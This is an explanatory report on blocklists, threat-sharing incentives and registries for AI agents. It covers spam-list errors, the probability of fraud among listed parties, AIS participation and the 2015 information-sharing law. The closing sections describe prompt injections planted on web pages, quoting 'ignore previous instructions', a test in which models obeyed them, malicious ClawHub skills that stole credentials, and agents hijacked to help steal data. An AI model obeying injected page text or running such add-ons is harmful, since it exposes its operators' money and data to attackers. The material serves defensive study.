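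Other errors never lead to a complaint. The same researchers built a tool that searches the web for trustworthy evidence that a blocked domain is legitimate, and in two months of 2025 it found 4,338 errors that the vendor confirmed. Customers had made about 3,400 complaints in an average two months, so complaints probably uncover only some of the errors. They might uncover an even smaller share in a market of AI agents. If a purchasing agent refuses an honest battery seller and buys elsewhere, its operator still gets a battery and has no reason to look into the refusal, while the seller notices only that it has fewer orders.

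### Many people behind one address

Spam blocklists have long blocked mail from innocent people who share an IP address with a spammer. In *Shades of Grey*, Sinha, Bailey and Jahanian (2008) tested four lists on just over a million emails that reached a university network over ten days. They used the spam filter SpamAssassin to decide which messages were legitimate. Spamhaus listed the senders of 0.6% of legitimate mail, SpamCop 2.3% and SORBS 9.5%. SORBS, which has since closed, had listed six of Google's mail servers. The fourth list, NJABL, listed the senders of only 0.2% of legitimate mail, but it missed 98% of the spam.

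These rates depend heavily on how SpamAssassin classifies messages. It normally labels a message as spam at five points. When the researchers raised the threshold to 5.5, the measured error rate for Spamhaus rose from 0.6% to 4.0%, although the list had not changed. SpamAssassin also comes configured with some blocklists, so its classifications may not have been independent of the lists being tested.

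The lists often flagged the same spam but rarely the same legitimate mail. Spamhaus caught about 64% of the spam, and 57% was caught by both Spamhaus and SpamCop. A server that refused only senders on both lists would have caught a little less spam than with Spamhaus alone, but avoided most of the errors. Agents could use two registries in the same way, provided neither copies the other.

*Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues, 2020) measured the problem of reused addresses across 151 public lists. It covered addresses that several customers share at the same time and addresses that an internet provider may give to one customer today and another tomorrow.

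To find shared addresses, the researchers contacted users of BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. If two users with the same address but different connection numbers answered at the same time, at least two people shared that address. To find reassigned addresses, the researchers used logs from small measuring devices that volunteers keep at home, and picked out networks where a device's address changed about once a day.

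About 60% of the lists contained at least one shared address, and 53% contained at least one reassigned address. The researchers found 29,700 shared and 22,700 reassigned addresses among the 2.2 million listed, a little over 1% each. The true numbers are probably much higher, because the method detects sharing only where at least two people use BitTorrent at the same time, and reassignment only near one of the devices.

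Most of the shared addresses had only two detectable users, but one had 78. Some reused addresses stayed on a list for all 44 days of the longer observation period. Reassigned addresses came off the lists after three days on average. If an address passes to a new customer every day, a three-day listing mainly affects customers who had nothing to do with the abuse.

Network operators often use blocklists to block traffic despite knowing that the lists can be inaccurate. In a survey of 65 operators by Ramanathan and colleagues, 59% used blocklists to block traffic directly. Of the 34 who answered a question about reassigned addresses, 76% thought reassignment made the lists less accurate. Ramanathan and colleagues recommend blocking reused addresses during an attack that floods a network with traffic, even though innocent users suffer. For spam, they suggest delaying mail from those addresses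 instead.

Agents may share infrastructure even more than home internet users do. Thousands of operators could run their agents through one cloud provider, and thousands of shops could take payment through one processor. A registry should therefore list the most specific identifier it can, such as the seller's own account, and mark any entry that other parties share.

### Lists that block everyone

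The worst errors have come from lists that no longer worked. When a DNSBL returns "listed" for every query, whether on purpose, by accident or through a change of ownership, any mail server that relies on it refuses all incoming mail.

*When DNSBLs Go Bad* (John Levine, CircleID, 2015) explains why some maintainers of closed lists deliberately list the whole internet: they want the attention of administrators whose servers still query the list. A maintainer who closes a list announces it and removes all the entries, but forgotten mail servers keep sending queries for years. Levine tried to stop queries to misspelled versions of his own list's name by using long delays and nonexistent name servers, but neither worked. The maintainers of AHBL, which had been popular for over a decade, listed the whole internet in January 2015, and as far as Levine knew it hardly helped.

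Word to the Wise's *list the world* (2018) explains why a blocklist can fail without most receivers noticing. Most use blocklists only to add points to a spam score, and a badly run list usually adds very few. Receivers suffer only if they trusted the list enough to reject mail outright.

Lewis and Sergeant advise maintainers against listing everyone, and Vixie refused to do it with the original blocklist. Iverson reports in *Status of relays.radparker.com* that the original list's old address was still receiving many queries in 2007, partly because one mail program used it by default. Vixie agreed that administrators should learn that the list was dead, but "not if it means bouncing somebody's e-mail just to make my point". Listing everyone would have caused senders' mail to bounce because of a mistake by the receivers.

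In March 2004, about six months after it closed, a list at monkeys.com began rejecting everyone. Fuhrman (2004), in *spamblocker turns into mail denial of service*, explained that its maintainer had retired it because of repeated attacks on its servers. The maintainer of another list, blackholes.us, gave up its servers' internet addresses, and the company that received them also got a constant stream of queries. DShield's *Check your email servers* reports that the company apparently grew tired of these and answered them all with "listed".

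An expired domain can accidentally have the same effect. Spam Resource's *Dead DNSBLs* (2020) explains that companies that hold unused domains often direct every possible name under them to one web page. Mail servers mistake the page's address for a listing. This happened to SpamCop, a list in active use, when its domain lapsed in January 2021. TechRadar's *Cisco antispam tool blocks thousands of emails following domain registration blunder* reports that thousands of organisations found their mail on the list.

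Querying a list's two test addresses every week would reveal all of these failures, and Levine wants mail software to do this automatically. An agent should check its registry more often, perhaps before every large purchase, and treat a failed test as providing no information about the seller.

### The cost of strict checking

A maintainer can avoid most false positives by demanding strong evidence, but will then reject many true reports. One example is the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, whose blocklist Bouwman and Le Pochat studied. A security specialist founded it in March 2020 as an online group where anyone could help find pandemic-related scams. Over 4,000 people and organisations joined within three months, and the coalition published its blocklist for free.

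Volunteers checked the first reports by hand. As reports increased, the organisers switched to an automatic rule based on VirusTotal, which then ran 84 scanners for domains. A domain went on the list if at least ten scanners flagged it as malicious. Domains with four to nine detections were supposed to get a manual review, and the system dropped those with fewer.

The threshold of ten out of 84 scanners was strict in practice, because only 23 of them detected more than 5% of the domains on the list. Almost half of those 23 had to flag a domain before the coalition accepted it. The coalition wanted to find scams that existing defences missed, but its rule accepted a scam only after many of those defences had found it.

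Only 5.14% of the domains that members submitted through the coalition's main sharing platform reached the blocklist. Commercial security companies supplied most of the entries, and some faced a lower threshold for listing because the organisers trusted them. Pandemic-related words appeared in 2.6% of the listed domain names, compared with 2.8% for "whatsapp".

Some of the rejected reports were bad warnings, since the two heaviest contributors drew on newly registered domains and website certificates, which would include many harmless sites. The study doesn't establish how many of the rejected domains were malicious, so the 5.14% measures how strict the rule was, not how much protection was lost.

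The researchers tested the blocklist's accuracy by visiting 250 domains within four hours of their listing. They judged three, or about 1%, to be legitimate. But 71% were already offline, and many others showed only a placeholder or sent visitors elsewhere. The researchers could classify only 29 sites as either abusive or legitimate, and the three legitimate ones make up about 10% of those. The true error rate is probably closer to 1%, because scam sites disappear much faster than honest ones, but three sites are too few for a precise estimate.

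For comparison, the researchers visited 250 domains from a looser list by the company DomainTools. About 13% were legitimate, roughly eleven times the share on the coalition's list. One was the site of a welding supplier that seems to have been listed because it was based in Wuhan. But 6% of the domains contained the pandemic-related abuse the coalition was looking for, against 2% on the coalition's list.

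*Sample Results From Processing a Large Feed of Shady Covid-Type Domains*, an analysis by the security company Symantec, reports a similar problem with other large lists. These lists contained slightly more false positives than real threats and a huge number of domains that hardly anyone visited.

The number of domains that counted as malicious depended heavily on how many scanners had to flag them. Of the three million domains with pandemic-related words that Bouwman and Le Pochat collected, at least one scanner flagged 188,305, at least four flagged about 6,400, and at least ten flagged 610. Human reviewers could have assessed the domains in the middle range, but the coalition had few reviewers. A tool that let all members help with reviews arrived in June, after most people had lost interest.

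The first report about the battery seller would fail any rule that requires ten independent detections. A registry could still publish it, marked as a single unconfirmed report, and let each operator decide how cautious to be. Publishing it is safe only if agents don't treat every entry as a reason to refuse.

### Why most listed parties can be innocent

A list that wrongly includes only a small share of innocent parties can still consist mostly of them, because innocent parties far outnumber hostile ones. Suppose a registry covers a market of 1,000,000 counterparties, of whom 1% are hostile, and it lists 40% of the hostile parties and 0.5% of the innocent ones. The list would then contain 4,000 hostile parties and 4,950 innocent ones.

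- Hostile parties on the list: 10,000 × 0.4 = 4,000
- Innocent parties on the list: 990,000 × 0.005 = 4,950
- Total entries: 8,950

So 55% of the entries (4,950/8,950) are innocent. In general, if b is the hostile share of the market, c is coverage and f is the share of innocent parties wrongly listed, the probability that a listed party is hostile is

p = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f).

Here p is about 45%. A listing is still strong evidence, since it raises the probability from 1% to 45%. If 10% of the market were hostile, about 90% of the same registry's listings would be correct. A registry that works well in a market full of fraud could therefore be wrong about most of its listings in a cleaner one, even if it operates the same way. To reach 90% in the original market, the maintainer would have to cut the error rate from 0.5% to about 0.045%.

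An agent should also consider how often it meets each party. Suppose each hostile party on the list approaches ten agents, while each innocent one is a popular shop that deals with 100 agents. The listed parties account for 40,000 hostile encounters and 495,000 innocent ones, so only 7% of the warnings agents receive are about a hostile party. A few wrongly listed marketplaces could have the same effect.

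The error rate can also be higher when counted by sender than by message. In the mail study by Sinha and colleagues, SORBS listed 27% of the legitimate senders but affected only 9.5% of legitimate messages, so its errors fell mostly on senders who sent little mail. An operator needs the error rate for its own dealings, which it can estimate by investigating a random sample of the warnings its agents receive.

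### When to refuse

An operator should refuse a listed party if dealing with it would lose money on average. Let p be the probability that the party is hostile, L the loss if it is, and V the value of the deal if it is honest. Refusing gains nothing and loses nothing. Going ahead gains V with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so the operator should refuse when

p × L > (1 − p) × V.

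Rearranging this gives a threshold: refuse when p is greater than V/(V + L).

Suppose a battery from an honest seller is worth $4 more to the firm than it costs, and a poor one leaves the firm $4 worse off. The firm breaks even when the chance that a seller is hostile is 4/8, or 50%. If a listed seller has a 45% chance of being hostile, the firm would gain about 40 cents on average by buying, so refusing every listed seller would be a mistake.

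That changes if the firm can easily buy elsewhere. Suppose an unlisted seller has the same battery for 20 cents more, and ignore the small chance that this seller is hostile too. An honest deal with the listed seller is then worth only the 20 cents saved. A fraud costs the firm $7.80, because it loses $4 and misses a gain of $3.80 from the other seller. The threshold falls to 0.20/8, or 2.5%, so the firm should refuse. But a factory that needs a spare part from its only supplier may reasonably deal with a listed party even at a 45% chance that it is hostile, if an honest delivery would save the factory far more than a fraud would cost.

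Prompt injection makes the possible loss much larger, because a hijacked agent can lose more than the price of one purchase. If L is $10,000 and V is $40, the threshold is about 0.4%. In the example market, 6,000 of the 991,050 unlisted parties are hostile, or 0.6%. If all 6,000 could hijack the agent, it would have to refuse everybody under the rule. The operator would do better to reduce L, for instance by limiting the agent's spending and giving it no access to other accounts.

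### When to check instead

An agent can also check a listed seller before dealing with it, for instance by looking for independent evidence that the seller is real or by having a third party hold the payment. Suppose such a check costs c and stops a share d of frauds without stopping any honest deals. The average result of dealing with a check is

(1 − p) × V − p × (1 − d) × L − c.

Checking is better than refusing if this is above zero. Suppose an honest deal is worth $40, a fraud costs $100, and a $3 check stops 90% of frauds. If agents make one deal with each of the 8,950 listed parties, the totals are as follows.

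| Response to a listing | Gain from honest deals | Loss from fraud | Cost of checks | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Deal as usual | $198,000 | $400,000 | $0 | −$202,000 |
| Check, then deal | $198,000 | $40,000 | $26,850 | $131,150 |

Without a check, the operators should refuse. With one, they gain about $15 per listed party, even though they still suffer 400 frauds.

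Checking everyone would not be worthwhile, because checking an unlisted party costs $3 and prevents an average loss of only about 54 cents (0.6% × 90% × $100). The registry is useful even though most of the parties it lists are innocent, because it identifies the 0.9% of parties for whom a check saves more than it costs.

The calculation depends on how good the check is. At d = 40%, checking would lose about $8 per listed party, and refusal would again be the better choice. A careful fraudster may also prepare for the most common checks, for example by creating fake reviews. Holding the payment is harder to defeat because it doesn't depend on judging the seller in advance.

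None of these sums includes the honest seller's losses. In the battery example with a second seller, each operator gives up only 20 cents by refusing an honest seller, so all 501 would readily refuse, losing about $100 together. The seller would lose $4 a sale, or $2,004, so it would have good reason to bear the cost of the check itself by offering to let the buyer test the battery before paying. A cheat would gain little from the same offer, since the test would expose the fraud before the buyer paid.

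## Who contributes, and why do so many members only take?

The firm that bought the poor battery has little reason to report the seller. Suppose the registry has 100 member firms. Writing up the fraud costs the buyer $50 in staff time, and the warning saves the other 99 members an average of $2 each, or $198 in total. The buyer gains nothing from the report because it already knows to avoid the seller.

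Now suppose each member discovers one fraud a year. If they all report, each spends $50 and saves $198, so each is $148 better off than if nobody reported. But a member that doesn't report while the others do saves the same $198 and spends nothing. A member is $50 better off not reporting, whatever the others do.

A larger registry doesn't give members a reason to contribute, because the member who writes a report gains nothing from it, however many others read it. A report saves the group more than it costs once more than 25 other members read it, and with 10,000 members it would save them almost $20,000.

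Besides taking staff time, reporting can harm the contributor. *Challenges and Opportunities of Blockchain for Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing* (2022) gives the example of a ransomware victim whose share price might fall if it shares evidence of the attack. The paper also warns that contributors may cut back if they receive little useful information from others.

That reaction can make a sharing group collapse quickly. Suppose members of the example registry report only while other members' warnings save them at least $100 a year, which takes 50 warnings. With 60 members reporting, each receives 59 warnings, worth $118. If ten stop, the other 50 receive 49 warnings each, worth $98, so they all stop too.

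Some members are silent because they have nothing to contribute, not because they are free-riding. A small firm may rarely discover a fraud that nobody else has reported.

### Does sharing replace a firm's own spending?

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled how sharing what they learn affects firms' security budgets and found that each firm spends less. A firm's overall security may rise or fall, but it can reach the level it would have chosen alone at a lower cost. Without an incentive to keep sharing, however, each firm will try to use the others' information while withholding its own, and the group will spend too little on security.

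A simplified version shows why. Suppose two firms each want $100,000 worth of protection, and when one shares, the other gets a quarter of the benefit of its spending. If neither shares, each spends $100,000. If both share, each needs to spend only $80,000, because a quarter of the other's $80,000 supplies the remaining $20,000.

Now suppose the first firm stops sharing. The second firm has to spend $100,000 again. A quarter of that, $25,000, still protects the first firm, which can cut its own spending to $75,000. Withholding saves the first firm another $5,000 and costs the second $20,000. The second firm now gets nothing in return for sharing, and if it stops too, each firm is back to spending $100,000.

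Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) reached a different conclusion about spending in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. They modelled firms that compete on price and found that sharing and security investment are "strategic complements", so more of one makes more of the other worthwhile. Sharing was also more valuable to larger firms and in more competitive industries. The result for competitive industries is a little surprising, since close rivals might seem to have the most reason to keep secrets from each other.

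Both papers are theoretical, and their conclusions depend on their assumptions. In practice, firms probably spend less when shared information replaces work they would otherwise do themselves, and more when it makes that work more productive. An entry for the battery seller means other firms don't have to test its batteries. A description of how sellers disguise worn batteries makes testing more useful, because staff know what to look for.

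A registry that only lists names could therefore reduce the number of reports it receives. In the earlier example, one victim in ten noticed and reported a fraud, which gave an 88% chance that at least one of the first 20 victims would report it. If nine in ten firms stopped testing their purchases because they relied on the registry, only one victim in a hundred would report the fraud, and the chance would fall to 18%.

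### A free service with few contributors

The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing service (AIS) is a good test of voluntary sharing because official inspectors have reviewed it repeatedly. The cybersecurity agency CISA has run it since 2016, and members can send and receive indicators automatically for free.

Very few members sent anything in the early years. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) that only 2 of 188 participants shared indicators with CISA in 2017, and 9 of 252 in 2018. The inspectors considered the shortage of contributors the main obstacle to better information. Of the 17 participants that gave feedback on quality, 11 complained that the indicators lacked the context needed to act on them.

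Free-riding only partly explains why many members take data without sharing any. Some members had incompatible file formats, and others wanted training on how to send information back. CISA had no staff dedicated to AIS, and the service's manager spent half of her time on it in 2017 and a fifth in 2018. The contributor count may also understate how many organisations took part. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) explains that organisations can send and receive AIS data through an ISAC or a commercial product, so one participant may represent many firms.

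The later figures come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The totals also include defensive measures, which are instructions for blocking or detecting a threat.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
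| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Between 2020 and 2022, the number of participants in Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) fell from 304 to 135 and the volume of indicators shared fell by 93%, but the two declines were largely unrelated. Membership halved in 2021, while volume fell by only 18%. In 2022, membership fell by only 15 participants, while volume fell by 92%, largely because one federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing them. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* attributes the agency's withdrawal to unspecified security concerns about transferring data to AIS.

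The inspectors partly blamed the loss of members on CISA's lack of a plan to recruit and keep them. CISA also stopped promoting the service in May 2022 without giving a reason. But that pause can't explain most of the loss, because the largest drop came the year before.

The recovery in 2024 also depended on one member, a cybersecurity platform that joined that March and began passing on indicators from its own customers. It added over 4 million entries to each of two collections, making up 89% of the one open to all participants and 83% of the one for federal agencies. Without these entries, the year's total would have been roughly 1.4 to 2.3 million, a much smaller rise from 2023.

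Even the 10.3 million is probably inflated, because it adds together collections that can contain the same indicators. In 2018, the federal feeds repeated the indicators that CISA sent to private members, and the platform's contributions may well be counted twice in the same way. The inspectors also could not validate CISA's figures for 2019 and 2020.

It's hard to tell how much the service helps its members. The members inspectors interviewed for the 2025 review found it useful, but only 10 of the 135 participants they approached gave feedback. Members that valued the service were presumably more likely to reply.

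### Companies that sell what they know

A company that sells threat information has a stronger reason to withhold it than the cheated firm does, because the information is its product.

Banks hire take-down companies to get fake copies of their login pages removed from the web. Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton obtained lists of phishing sites from several sources, including companies that were not sharing their lists with each other. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a summary of their 2008 paper, reports that one company often knew about a fake page for a bank that had hired another company. The hired company did not know about the page, so it took no action.

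According to Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*, over a third of the pages impersonating the client banks of two large take-down companies were unknown to the company responsible for removing them. Moore and Clayton found that these sites stayed up about five days longer. Sites that the responsible company learned of after someone else had detected them stayed up about two days longer. Withholding may not explain all of the delay, since a site that one company misses may also be harder to remove.

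Moore and Clayton estimated that take-down companies' failure to share data put an extra $326 million a year at risk. They called their model "rough and ready", and it used only two companies' lists. They wanted take-down companies to share their data, as antivirus companies had shared samples of suspicious code since the early 1990s. They thought the banks could insist on this because they were paying the take-down companies.

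Eric Olson, a vice-president at the security company Cyveillance, disagreed in a comment on the summary. He argued that finding phishing sites takes heavy investment, and that the best companies would leave the business if they had to give their results to weaker competitors. This is a reasonable objection to compulsory free sharing, but companies could still trade. If one company finds 1,000 sites that attack a rival's clients, and the rival finds 200 that attack the first company's clients, they could exchange 200 each and the rival could pay for the other 800.

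More recent evidence suggests that selective sharing is still common. In *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) sent 30 security vendors harmless programs that imitated keystroke-recording software to make them look suspicious. When a vendor ran one in a sandbox, an isolated computer for testing suspicious files, the program contacted a web domain with a unique name, which identified the vendor that had originally received the program and included a coded description of the machine that ran it.

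The program also left behind a modified copy of itself. If the vendor passed that copy to someone who ran it, the copy contacted another unique domain whose name included the earlier steps, so the researchers could follow a program through up to five generations of copies. They could also distinguish a company that ran the program from one that had only received the domain and looked it up.

About two-thirds of the 30 vendors (roughly 20) analysed the programs, but only 17% (roughly 5) shared what they extracted. Four vendors acted as hubs, collecting information and passing it on to the rest. Vendors usually extracted the indicators within seconds but often took hours or days to share them. As a result, others took up to 20% longer to block or suspend the domains.

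The researchers may have missed some sharing, for example if a customer blocked a domain without looking it up. Vendors may also have had little interest in passing on a harmless program. But when information did spread, somebody almost always acted against the supposed threat, so the low rate of sharing probably does real harm.

A registry's maintainer could use similar markers to find out which members contribute. It could send each member's purchasing agents a different test fraud, then see which members noticed the fraud and which reported it. This would distinguish free-riders from members that had never found anything worth reporting.

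### Legal protection and the 2015 law

Fear of legal trouble may also keep companies from sharing. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 limits the liability, including under antitrust law, of companies that share signs of cyberattack with the government or each other. It also exempts what they send the government from freedom-of-information requests. In the registry example, such protection could lower the $50 cost of a report if part of that money pays for a lawyer, but it gives the author no benefit from reporting.

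The law expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress renewed it on 12 November until 30 January 2026, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. It lapsed again for a few days before Congress extended it on 3 February to the end of September. Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains that this renewal was retroactive to the original expiry date. DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reports that another temporary extension moved the deadline to 11 December 2026.

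These lapses seem to have had little immediate effect. Paubox, an email company, reports that Errol Weiss, the security chief of the health sector's ISAC, said the 2025 lapse had almost no effect on sharing among its members. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, said much the same in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations that were considering sharing for the first time or sharing more.

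Both work for sharing organisations and want Congress to renew the law, so they had reason to exaggerate the damage. That makes their accounts of little damage fairly credible. But the first lapse lasted only six weeks, and many companies probably expected Congress to restore the protection, so it is weak evidence of what permanent expiry would do.

AIS's record is better evidence that legal protection isn't enough by itself. The law was in force the whole time the service shrank from 304 participants in 2020 to 105 in 2024.

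The dispute over renewing the information-sharing law is mostly about government pressure on social media companies over what people post. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, is blocking a long-term extension until Congress also restricts that pressure. The Trump administration wants a straightforward renewal, as do 35 business groups that wrote to congressional leaders on 1 November asking for ten more years (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House version of the annual defence bill includes a ten-year extension, but the Senate version doesn't.

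On 8 December, the House introduced a temporary spending bill that would extend the law again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). The law will lapse on 11 December unless Congress acts. A longer renewal may be easier next year, when Democrats take control of the Senate. They are expected to give Paul's post to Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored a ten-year extension.

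The law might not protect everyone who reports to an agent registry. It covers technical threats, such as ways to exploit a security flaw or bypass a security control. A prompt injection that hijacks agents would probably qualify, but a seller that ships worn batteries probably wouldn't. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but would still like Congress to update them.

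### Paying for reports, requiring them or making them easier

A registry could use membership fees to pay for reports. In the example, a payment of $51 would make reporting slightly profitable for the cheated firm. The other 99 members would each pay about 52 cents and save $2. But if the registry paid for every report, members would have an incentive to send as many as possible, including useless ones.

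Fees can also pay professionals to gather evidence, as Spamhaus' subscriptions do. A registry then doesn't need to persuade victims to provide it, but this creates the problem Moore and Clayton found. Two registries competing for paying operators each have a reason to withhold their best warnings from the other's customers.

Public funding avoids that conflict but has limits. AIS costs an average of $1 million a month, or about $114,000 a year for each of its 105 participants. That money pays for distributing reports, but members still bear the cost of writing them. A public service also depends on its agency's budget and priorities. Daniel says CISA has issued fewer alerts over the past year, and blames cuts in staff and funding.

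A reciprocity rule would let members read warnings only if they also contribute. In the example, access to 99 warnings a year is worth $198, so a member would rather spend $50 writing one report than lose that access. The rule would hurt small firms that rarely discover anything to report. Excluding them would leave them unprotected, even though letting them read the list costs almost nothing.

Members can also satisfy such a rule with useless reports. *Rethinking Information Sharing for Actionable Threat Intelligence* (2017) notes that someone who contributes outdated indicators isn't a free-rider in the usual sense, but still isn't contributing meaningfully. A related paper, *Beyond Free Riding* (2017), proposes judging participation by the quality of the indicators. Volume is a poor measure because members could meet a quota by repeating themselves, as the public STIX sources often did.

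The registry could instead give credit for each report according to how many other members later encountered the seller. A report on a seller that had already disappeared would earn no credit. The registry would have to confirm the fraud first, because otherwise members could earn the most credit by falsely reporting a popular shop. There seems to be little published evidence on how well any reciprocity rules work in practice.

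Anonymity reduces the risk to a contributor's reputation. AIS already offers some anonymity, because CISA needs a private member's consent to reveal its identity to other federal bodies, but this wasn't enough to persuade most members to contribute. Anonymity doesn't reduce the work of writing a report, and it makes the report harder to assess. A registry could give each member a permanent pseudonym, so readers could see how accurate that member's earlier reports were without learning which firm had been cheated.

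**Automatic reporting** has the best evidence, at least for increasing the volume of data shared. The platform that joined AIS in 2024 passed on its customers' data as it arrived, and supplied far more than all the other members combined. Spam traps also report automatically.

AI agents are well suited to automatic reporting. A purchasing agent already has the seller's listing, the order and the payment address, so it could complete most of a report as soon as its operator disputes a payment. Operators would still gain nothing from sending reports, but many would probably leave automatic reporting on if it took no effort. Some would object that the reports reveal what they buy, so the agent should remove details such as quantities and delivery addresses.

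Automatic reports will contain more mistakes, but they can still be worthwhile. Suppose the 100 members meet 1,000 different frauds a year and report 3% of them by hand. The 30 reports save $5,940 and cost $1,500 to write, for a net gain of $4,440. Suppose instead that the agents send 1,000 reports automatically, and only 200 are correct. Each report costs $1 to send and $10 for the registry to check. The 200 correct reports save $39,600 and all 1,000 cost $11,000, for a net gain of $28,600. This assumes the checks catch all the mistakes.

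The checks would cost the registry $10,000 of that, so it would need fees or public money. Automatic reporting also can't reveal a fraud that nobody has noticed, such as a poor battery that nobody has tested.

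## Which registries and threat feeds for AI agents exist, and do they work?

Several registries record AI agents' identities or the ratings others give them, and at least one feed warns agents about known attacks. Researchers have found serious faults in the largest rating system, and the feed's documentation gives no figures on how well the feed works. Attackers are already targeting agents through web pages and add-ons.

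### Prompt injections on web pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions". They also searched two services that catalogue machines connected to the internet. They confirmed 15,387 of the 31,206 matches as prompt injections, on 11,722 pages.

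The archive alone had 9,676 of these pages, about eight per million addresses. An agent browsing at random would rarely meet one, but agents visit the sites their tasks require, and shopping and job-listing sites had unusually high rates even among fairly popular websites.

Most of the injections weren't meant to cheat anyone. Some had several aims, but the most common, in 8,894 cases, was to disrupt the AI, usually by telling it to output nonsense. In 4,093 cases the aim was to stop AI from reusing personal details or copyrighted text, and in 3,096 it was to expose bots. Only 1,521 were meant to promote a product, website or person, and 13 to steal data. A website that tells AI scrapers to return random numbers may spoil a purchasing agent's work, though its owner probably just wants scrapers to leave the site alone. A registry's maintainer would have to decide whether to treat such a website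 as a hostile counterparty.

Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. This suggests that a short list of hostile phrases could catch many attacks, but the researchers searched for known phrases, so they were bound to find mostly attackers who reused familiar wording. A list of phrases would also produce many false positives. In the web archive, 57% of the matches were harmless, for instance because they came from tutorials about prompt injection. Google had the same trouble with a similar search, which it described in April 2026. The matches it classed as malicious increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gave no absolute numbers.

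Many injections last long enough for even a slow list to be useful. Khodayari and colleagues looked for older copies of pages that had an injection in October, and found that 66% of the pages with an older copy already had one a year earlier. This method misses injections that appeared and vanished in between. When the researchers looked forwards instead, about a third of 4,608 injections in the body of web pages had gone by January 2026, or at least no longer appeared in their browser.

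The researchers tested the injections by asking 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of them, with each page in four formats. The models obeyed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was highest, at 8%, when small models read the pages as plain text, which removes the clues that an instruction was hidden. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

These models were only writing summaries, so the test doesn't show how often an agent with access to money would obey. But even 1.6% can be too high. In the earlier example, where a hijacking cost $10,000 and an honest deal was worth $40, the operator should refuse the deal if the chance of being hijacked is above 0.4%.

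### Malicious add-ons

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that became very popular in early 2026. Its users share add-ons, called skills, through a public marketplace named ClawHub. A skill is mainly written instructions, so installing one lets a stranger tell the agent what to do.

The security company Koi Security began auditing ClawHub in late January 2026. It counted 341 malicious skills in a report listed in the bibliography of *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026). *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) says that Koi disclosed the campaign on 1 February and that by 5 February another security team, Antiy CERT, had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts. One account had published 677 of them. The skills installed programs that stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

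The attackers gave their malicious skills names that resembled those of popular skills and inflated their download counts and ratings, so they appeared above the real ones. Publishing a skill required only a single file and an account more than a week old.

A blocklist of twelve publishers would have covered all 1,184 skills, at least until the attackers opened new accounts. Shared lists work best against prolific attackers like these. *Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate scan in which reviewers confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand. That figure is lower partly because the reviewers didn't have time to check everything their scanner flagged. It includes copies, since attackers often republished the same skill under a new name.

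Attackers have also hijacked agents already running on victims' machines. In a September 2025 attack known as s1ngularity, the attackers used these agents to help steal data (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2026).

ClawHub now shows verdicts from three automated scanners, which together work rather like a blocklist. One uses a language model, one checks files against fixed rules (static analysis), and the third is VirusTotal. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the scanners disagreed on 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 skills that all three had assessed by June. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these skills, but all three flagged only 446.

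To find out which scanner was right, two security specialists reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts. They took these from a pool of 276 skills whose files exactly matched copies archived in March, and weighted the results to represent all 276.

| Scanner | Share of skills needing review that it flagged | Share of its flags the specialists agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 67% |
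| Static analysis | 22% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% |

Passing all three scanners was weak evidence that a skill was safe, because the specialists thought that about 24% of the skills no scanner had flagged needed human review.

These figures come closest to measuring coverage and false positives for any list in this section, but they don't measure how well the scanners find malicious skills. The specialists flagged 69 of the 180 skills as having a definite concern that a person should look at. Malicious skills are presumably much rarer. If they made up 2% of the marketplace, and the language model performed as it did in this test, catching 61% of them and wrongly flagging 19% of the rest, only about 6% of its flags would be for malicious skills.

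Users provide little extra evidence. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of the 65,175 skills listed in June had no stars or comments. Yet 85% of the skills they could read mentioned sensitive abilities, such as running commands or using the network.

### How ERC-8004 works

ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for registering agents, has three registries. Its identity registry gives each agent a numbered token, which the owner can transfer. The token points to a registration file, usually stored elsewhere, that describes the agent and its services. The owner can also record a payment address.

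The reputation registry stores feedback. Anyone except the agent's owner and authorised operators can submit a number, two labels for what the number measures, and a link to supporting evidence. Reviewers can revoke their feedback, but the record stays public. Anyone can respond to the feedback.

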